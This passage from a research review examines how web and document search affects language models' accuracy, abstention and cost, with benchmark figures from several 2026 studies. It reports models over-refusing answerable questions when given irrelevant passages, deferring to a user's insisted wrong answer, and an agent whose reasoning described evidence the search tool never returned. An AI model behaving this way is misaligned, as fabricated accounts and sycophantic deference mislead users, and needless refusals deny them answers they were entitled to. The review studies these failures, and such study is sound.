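| Unanswerable questions, model answered anyway | 46.5 → 52.4 | 47.7 → 50.8 |

Search raised overall accuracy because the correct answers it added outnumbered the correct abstentions it removed. GPT-4o-mini gained 14.2 points on the answerable half of the test and lost 5.9 on the unanswerable half, so search would lower its overall score only if more than about 71% of the questions had no answer. A test with only answerable questions would not show the loss.

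The average overstates the loss for a typical model because Hermes3-3B, a small model, fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average, and Kimi-K2 rose slightly. The judge disagreed with a human annotator in 16 of 100 cases, so small changes are uncertain.

In one published example, Kimi-K2 was asked for the latest coordinates of Atlantis. Without search, it replied that nobody had ever confirmed a location, but after one search it gave the latitude and longitude of the Richat Structure, a rock formation in Mauritania that enthusiasts have linked to the legend.

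The problem is clearer in newer models. For *HopRefusalBench*, Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 889 questions that chain several facts together but can't be answered because one step has a flaw, of the same three types. They tested ten models with thinking switched off, and counted an abstention as right only if the model gave the right reason. Nine of the ten scored lower with search. GPT-5.4's score fell only from 28.5% to 25.2%, but more of its answers changed than that suggests. With search, it lost right abstentions on 10.4% of all the questions (36.4% of those it had got right) and gained them on 7.1% (9.9% of those it had got wrong). Some of those answers might have changed on any rerun.

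### Tokens Per Correctness

To measure what the extra searching costs, Xie and colleagues define Tokens Per Correctness (TPC) as total cost divided by the number of correct responses, where a right abstention counts as correct:

TPC = Σ(g + 0.25x + 500s) / number correct

For each question, g is the number of tokens the model writes, x is the number it reads, and s is the number of searches. The weights convert all three to a common unit, the price of one written token.

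Suppose a model faces five answerable and five unanswerable questions, and TPC counts each token read as a quarter of a token written and each search as 500 tokens written. Without search, the model writes 150 tokens and reads 40 per question, for a weighted total of 150 + 10 = 160. If it gives three right answers and three right abstentions, TPC is 1,600/6, or about 267. With one search per question, it still writes 150 tokens but reads 600, so the weighted total is 150 + 150 + 500 = 800. If it now gives five right answers but only two right abstentions, TPC is 8,000/7, or about 1,143. Searching adds one correct response but more than quadruples TPC.

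The weight of 500 is probably far too low. The paper derives it from prices of $5 per thousand searches and $0.60 per million written tokens, but at those prices one search costs as much as 8,333 tokens. With a weight of 8,333, TPC in the example would be about 12,300. Even with a weight of 500, search doubled the average TPC of the nine models, from 382 to 765.

### Reasoning, noisy results and long conversations

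Xie and colleagues conclude that over-searching is worse in reasoning models and deep research systems. The evidence that these systems have a higher TPC is strong. OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research had a TPC of about 38,900, which the paper describes as over 221 times that of the base configuration, GPT-4o-mini without search, but this is about 38 times the TPC of o4-mini with ordinary search.

The evidence that reasoning itself reduces abstention is weaker. The paper reports that abstention falls from GPT-4o-mini to o4-mini and again to the deep research system, but when GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini both had search, o4-mini abstained slightly more often. Between low and high reasoning effort, o4-mini's abstention fell only from 46.6% to 45.4%, a difference of about seven questions, while its TPC nearly tripled. With search, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B lost 2.1 points and the standard version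 lost 0.3. This difference fits the paper's conclusion but is also small.

Allowing more searches had a larger effect. o4-mini abstained on 52.3% of unanswerable questions with no searches, but on only 46.3% when allowed up to 19. Its accuracy on answerable questions peaked at around seven searches, and its overall accuracy was 60.9% with a limit of three and 60.1% with a limit of 19.

When six models searched a noisier source, a general web crawl with the Wikipedia pages removed, their average TPC was 3.6 times as high as with current Wikipedia, but they abstained about as often (50.1% against 50.2%). Live web search had the highest rate of correct answers (72.3%) and the lowest abstention rate (46.5%). Obviously poor search results may help a model recognize that there is no answer to find, whereas the open web usually returns something that looks like an answer.

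Earlier turns in a conversation also affect abstention. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the same final question after up to eight others. It abstained less often when the earlier questions were answerable or mixed, and about as often or slightly more when they were all unanswerable. TPC rose in every case. Xie and colleagues call this a snowball effect of searching, but the model may be continuing the pattern of the earlier turns, so the effect might also appear without search.

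### Evidence that an answer is unknown

Abstention was closely linked to the content of the retrieved passages. GPT-4o-mini labelled each passage according to whether it contained evidence that the question was flawed or had no known answer. On unanswerable questions, the six models abstained 16% to 20% of the time when none of the passages contained such evidence, and 89% to 99% of the time when all of them did.

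A likely reason is that models tend to report what the retrieved text contains. If a passage says that nobody has located Atlantis, the text supports abstaining. Without such a passage, the model has to infer that no answer exists from a failed search, which may have failed only because the query was wrong.

Only 13% to 22% of the passages retrieved for unanswerable questions contained evidence against answering. Such evidence is rare because people mostly write about what they know. Someone writing about tigers describes their cubs and has no reason to add that tigers don't lay eggs. And when a user asks about Georgia without saying whether they mean the country or the state, no page can show which one they meant.

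These figures don't prove that the passages caused the abstentions. Well-documented flaws may be easier to recognise even without the passages, and a model may search for confirmation after identifying a possible flaw. Xie and colleagues added ten artificial documents per question to the collection, each explaining why the information was unavailable. Abstention rose by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search tool seldom ranked these documents highly.

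In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) ran a more direct test. They took a Wikipedia collection and removed the pages that answered 557 ordinary questions. A normal search tool still returned its five best matches, however poor. In the test condition, the tool instead returned the message "No reliable results were found for this query", with a note that the collection might not contain the information. The average abstention rate across Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 24.4% to 83.7%, and wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%.

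The message barely affected stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 abstained 1.4% of the time without it and 3.2% with it. They answered from memory, correctly on 39% of the questions and wrongly on up to 43%. Unlike OverSearchQA's questions, these had answers a model might know, so ignoring the message was sometimes better. Search-R1, an agent trained to search, abstained less than 1% of the time. In 72% of its wrong runs, its reasoning described finding information that the tool never returned.

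### What the remedies cost

Xie and colleagues also tried three changes to the instructions. One warned the model that a question might be unanswerable, another added five worked examples, and a third had the model judge whether the question was answerable before responding. The table gives averages for six models with search, in per cent.

| Remedy | Answerable questions right | Abstained on unanswerable |
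|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 50.2 |
| Warning | 69.9 | 60.2 |
| Worked examples | 69.6 | 63.4 |
| Judging the question first | 69.9 | 61.5 |
| Artificial documents | 70.9 | 53.8 |

The worked examples raised abstention by 13.2 points and lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. If an invented answer and a lost right answer count equally, that is worthwhile whenever more than 12% of questions are unanswerable. The gain may be smaller in practice, because the examples closely resemble the test questions. One example asks who will be president of the United States in 2050. Some models also lost more accuracy than the averages suggest. Llama 3.3 70B lost 5.5 points with the warning, and GPT-4o-mini lost 6.1 points when it judged the question first.

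Training can teach abstention too, but ordinary training for search discourages it. *BAPO* (2026) reports that search agents trained by reinforcement learning almost never say they don't know. They typically get a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including abstaining, so guessing can raise their reward but never lower it. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, added a reward, r, for abstaining. Abstaining then has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below r. A fixed reward of just 0.05 made a model with no earlier search training abstain 99.9% of the time, probably because its early answers were seldom right and so brought little reward.

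Zhang and colleagues instead set the reward for abstaining separately for each question. If an earlier version of the model got the question right in a share p of its attempts, the reward started at 1 − p^0.2. Abstaining therefore earned 0.13 on a question it had solved half the time and 0.45 on one it had solved 5% of the time. The system then adjusted the reward if the model abstained too much or too little overall. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to search gave 529 right answers per 1,000 questions instead of 552, and about 279 wrong ones instead of 436. The questions came from standard tests with known answers, so the result shows that the model learned to abstain when it was likely to fail, but doesn't show whether it could recognise a question with no answer.

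### Refusing questions the model could answer

Retrieval can also cause the opposite error, in which a model refuses questions it could answer. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) first identified which answers small standard models knew by asking them each question repeatedly without documents. Qwen2.5-7B never refused a question it knew when it had no documents, but it refused 35.5% of them when given ten irrelevant passages.

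The percentages imply a set of 300 questions, of which the model could answer 152. When all ten passages were irrelevant, it refused 54 of the questions it could answer and 55 of the 148 it couldn't, so its refusals had almost no relation to whether it could answer. When one of the ten passages was relevant, it refused no questions.

This seems to contradict the OverSearchQA results, where search made models too willing to answer. The passages probably explain part of the difference. A search about Atlantis brings up proposed locations, which a model can repeat, whereas Zhou, Huang and colleagues used passages that did not support an answer. Their models were also small and did not reason at length, though reasoning models can also abstain too often. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Qwen3-235B-Thinking had an average rate of 12.0% for over-abstention, which means abstaining when the supplied text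 was sufficient.

R-tuning, which trains a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong, also made the model refuse more questions it knew the answers to. When all the passages were irrelevant, its refusal rate on these questions rose from 35.5% to 67.8%. Adding irrelevant passages to the training examples cut that rate to 27.0%. But when one passage did contain the answer, the model trained this way gave about 193 right answers, compared with 259 before training, apparently because it had learned to distrust useful passages as well as useless ones.

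A search tool that reports its own failures has a similar drawback, because it can report them wrongly. When Chandradevan and colleagues had a language model judge the results, the tool wrongly reported failure at least once on about a third of the answerable questions in one set, and Qwen3-32B's accuracy on them fell from 32.0% to 24.0%. A model also shouldn't always abstain when the retrieved text is insufficient. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that leading models still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time in such cases.

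Zhou, Huang and colleagues therefore tried first checking the model's confidence without documents and letting it answer from memory when confidence was high. Combined with the training on irrelevant passages, this reduced the refusal of known questions from 27.0% to 17.6% and raised the share of responses that were either right answers or proper refusals from 62.0% to 72.9%. The method measures confidence by how well 16 answers to the same question agree, so it requires much more computation than answering once.

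## Whether search corrects a belief the model already holds

A model that answers from memory when it is confident will sometimes be wrong, and search is supposed to correct these errors. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, measured how often search corrects them, using questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory.

The questions came from *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which combines 830 of BrowseComp's questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. People labelled the documents that contain each answer. Pagadala and colleagues ran two open models as search agents, Qwen3.5-35B on 25 questions and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B on 26. In half the runs, the conversation already included the model's own wrong answer, worded as a best guess. The agent could search for up to 20 rounds, and each search listed five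 documents with titles and short previews.

The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in the right answer. A passage is decisive if it contains the evidence that settles the question and neutral if it doesn't.

| Condition | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided search | about 33 | about 16 |
| Answer page placed first in the results | about 55 | about 24 |
| Neutral passage in the prompt | about 39 | about 19 |
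| Decisive passage in the prompt | 88 | 40 |

Every starting answer was wrong, so these percentages are the share of wrong answers that the models corrected. The paper gives counts only for the last row. Qwen3.5 was right in 23 of 25 runs without its earlier answer in the conversation and 21 of 25 with it. Nemotron was right in 12 of 26 without it and 9 of 26 with it. The other rows are calculated from differences the paper reports and could be off by about three percentage points. The samples are small, and Nemotron's gain from having the page placed first could be due to chance.

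### Finding and opening the page

In unaided search, the results included an answer page in only 44% of Qwen3.5's runs and 37% of Nemotron's. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, found the same problem when they tested six agents on all 830 questions. For five of the agents, 52% to 64% of errors came from runs that never retrieved an answer page. All six used the same retriever, so the differences between them came from their queries.

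A wrong belief can also form during the search and then direct it. One question asked for a state bird and gave the clue that the state borders a region of a neighbouring country. The agent GLM 5.1 took this to mean that the state could be outside the United States, settled on Uttarakhand in India, and interpreted the remaining clues to fit it. It answered with the Himalayan monal, but the correct answer was the mountain bluebird, the state bird of Idaho.

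When Pagadala and colleagues placed the answer page first, both models still opened a decisive source in only about 40% of runs. The models could sometimes answer correctly without opening one. Qwen3.5 was right in about 55% of these runs, so previews or other pages must sometimes have been enough. In a separate test on 100 questions, listing 20 pages per search instead of five raised the share of answer pages retrieved by 8.6 points but raised accuracy by only 0.5 points, with a confidence interval from −5 to 6.

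### Accepting the evidence

To isolate this stage, Pagadala and colleagues gave four models passages that included the answer instead of having them search. Each model received between 285 and 542 questions that it had answered wrongly closed-book. The table shows the percentage it then answered correctly, depending on whether its old answer appeared in the conversation and who stated that answer.

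| Model | Old answer not mentioned | Model had stated it confidently | User insisted on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 96.5 | 95.4 | 94.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.9 | 92.9 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 93.7 | 93.7 | 90.2 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 73.2 | 57.2 | 40.3 |

When not reminded of their old answers, three of the four models corrected about 95% of their errors. A wrong closed-book answer therefore does little by itself to prevent correction, though many of these answers were probably guesses because the questions were so obscure. A well-known fact may be harder to override. In *MemoReason* (2026), all nine models were worse at extracting an answer from a document when that answer differed from the familiar one, and the drop was significant for six of them.

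Nemotron often returned to its old answer when the conversation already included it. It did so 27.5% of the time when it had stated the answer confidently, and 49.1% when the user insisted on it. The user's insistence led gpt-oss to miss 67 questions that it otherwise got right. It gave the user's answer to only 19 of these and abstained on 34. The user's message also asked the model to confirm the claim, so some of those abstentions may have been refusals to do so.

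### Completing the answer

Nemotron often failed even with the decisive passage in its prompt from the start. In 19 of 51 completed runs, it kept searching until it ran out of rounds and then returned no text, even when asked for a final answer with no tools available. In four more, it gave the right answer in bold type, which the scoring program rejected. That leaves at most seven runs in which it might have misread or rejected the evidence. The program marked the other 21 right.

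Nemotron was right 93 times out of 104 when given the same passages without a search tool. Access to search may therefore have more than halved its accuracy, though the two tests also put the passage in different parts of the prompt. Both models had thinking switched off in the search tests, so a reasoning model might finish more often or search even longer.

### A user's wrong guess

A wrong belief affects different models at different stages. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, created small collections of documents about fictional people and events, some supporting the right answer and some a wrong one. In some runs, the user named the wrong answer, said they were unsure, and asked the agent to check. The table shows how this changed the results, in percentage points, for four of the models.

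| Model | Answered correctly | Found evidence for the right answer | Opened that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | −55.5 | −55.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | −9.5 | −32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | −0.5 | −7.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +2.0 | +2.0 | +0.5 |

GPT-5.6 Luna tended to include the user's suggested name in its queries, so the keyword search returned pages about that name. Qwen3-Next usually found the opposing evidence but opened it less often. MiniMax M2.5 opened it in most runs but still often gave the user's answer. Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 showed no detectable loss. Because the facts were fictional, the experiment tests deference to a user's belief and can't show how a model treats its own beliefs.

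Opening more evidence against its leading answer doesn't guarantee that a model will answer more accurately. An instruction to search for such evidence raised Qwen3-Next's accuracy by 23.0 points and GLM-5's by 30.1, but lowered MiniMax M2.5's by 10.5, even though MiniMax opened opposing evidence more often.

### Searching to confirm a guess

According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, the study behind *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that agents often guess an answer from memory and then use the web to confirm it. The researchers, from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, call this intrinsic knowledge dependence and measure it in three ways.

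The first is closed-book accuracy. Six models attempted four tests, including BrowseComp, without the tools normally used for them. They scored between 20.4% and 62.0%, with an average of 38.9%, when a question counted as right if any of four attempts succeeded.

The second measure traces where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries used information from the model's own reasoning instead of a retrieved page, and the share passed 60% late in the search. When a search did return supporting evidence, the four models tested mentioned it in the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time. But a query based on the model's reasoning need not contain a guess at the final answer, because the measure would also count a good new lead that the agent thought of.

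For the third measure, the researchers removed every document that supported the right answer. Average accuracy fell from 26.1% closed-book to 6.2% with search. The agents abandoned most of their right answers when they found no support, which fits poorly with the idea that they stick to their existing beliefs. Part of the fall may come from the instructions, which were to make a best guess in the closed-book test but, by default, to avoid unsupported speculation in the search test. The harm rate of at least 82% for MiniMax M2.5 in this test may therefore include cases where the model could recall the right answer but did not give it.

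Liu and colleagues' results seem to contradict the claim that agents rely on memory. On 366 questions where some agents retrieved an answer page and others did not, those that did were right 73.8% of the time and the others 2.2%. Liu and colleagues take the 2.2% as an upper limit on what the agents could answer closed-book. However, three of their six agents used models that scored between 22.5% and 25.5% closed-book in *LiveBrowseComp*, with four attempts per question. Both results make sense if agents seldom offer a remembered answer after a failed search.

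Memory can also help an agent find the page, because a model that already has a candidate answer can search for it by name. The close link between retrieving the page and answering correctly therefore doesn't show that the page supplied the answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate skill at writing queries from prior knowledge.

### When memory cannot help

To remove the advantage of memory, *LiveBrowseComp* uses 335 human-written questions that each depend on an obscure fact published in the previous 90 days. One asks for the title of a 2026 short film. Its clues include a production company named after zero-based budgeting, in which every budget starts from zero.

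Every model tested scored below 2% without search. With search, eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2% on the new questions, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper's results table shows drops of 13.8 to 35.8 points, averaging 28.6, although the paper's summary and The Decoder both describe a drop of about 25 to 40. People searching the web solved 30% of BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, which suggests the new questions are not much harder in themselves.

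The loss of remembered answers doesn't fully explain the drop. MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% closed-book and lost 32.4 points. GLM 5.1 scored only 23.3% closed-book but lost 34.1 points, which is more than its whole closed-book score, even though that score allowed four attempts. Partial knowledge probably helps too, for example by letting a model rule out candidates or recognise a promising page. Some of the drop could also come from recent pages being harder for the models' search tool to find.

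### Crediting a score to retrieval

A high score on a search test therefore doesn't show how much the search contributed. On BrowseComp, again with four attempts, MiniMax M2.5 scored 73.0% with tools and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 69.8%, although tools had added 28.5 points for MiniMax and 49.4 for DeepSeek. But MiniMax had fewer wrong answers to repair, because it did better without tools. Dividing each gain by the share of questions the model got wrong closed-book gives minimum repair rates of 51% for MiniMax and 62% for DeepSeek, which are much closer. Even this difference may be exaggerated, because DeepSeek took the closed-book test with thinking switched off, which probably lowered its score.

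Subtracting the closed-book score can also understate the benefit of search. A model that guesses the right answer in one attempt out of four can't identify which guess is correct, so a search that confirms the right one helps.

A cleaner test keeps the model fixed and changes only what it can retrieve. Chen and colleagues did this with GPT-4.1, which scored 14.6% with a keyword search engine, 35.4% with a stronger retriever, and 93.5% when given all the labelled evidence. The model's memory was the same each time, so the gains came from the text it was given. Another option is a model that knows less. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) uses Qwen3-32B to write the final answers because it scored 18.6% on the test questions without retrieval, compared with 36.7% for DeepSeek.

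### Resisting false text and accepting true text

A model that ignored every retrieved page would never adopt a false claim from one, but search could never correct its errors. Researchers therefore need to measure both how well a model resists false text and how often true text corrects it. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) defines the stubborn rate as the share of correct closed-book answers that a model keeps when given false text, and the persuasion rate as the share of wrong closed-book answers that it corrects when given true text.

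Neither of the two main studies here tests the same model on both correcting a wrong answer and resisting a false document. Pagadala and colleagues supplied true or neutral passages, and the only false claim was in the conversation. *LiveBrowseComp* tested whether models keep right answers when supporting evidence is missing, not whether they resist a false document. It also measured evidence use in some of the same models, but it counted mentions of the evidence, which doesn't show whether a wrong answer was corrected.

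*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) comes closer to testing this by giving three small models a correct passage and a misleading one for the same questions. With the correct passage, the models answered between 53.3% and 72.8% of the questions correctly. With the misleading one, 59.6% of their answers repeated the passage's false claim and only 4.3% were right.

Making a model more sceptical of retrieved text also makes it omit some true claims, so whether this helps overall depends on how much of the text is false. Yang and colleagues' instruction to compare tool output with prior knowledge reduced the repetition of false claims in summaries by 9.7 points and of true claims by 4.4 points. If a tenth of the claims are false, then for every 100 claims the instruction removes about one false claim and four true ones. If repeating a false claim is as bad as omitting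 a true one, the instruction helps overall only when more than 31% of the claims are false.
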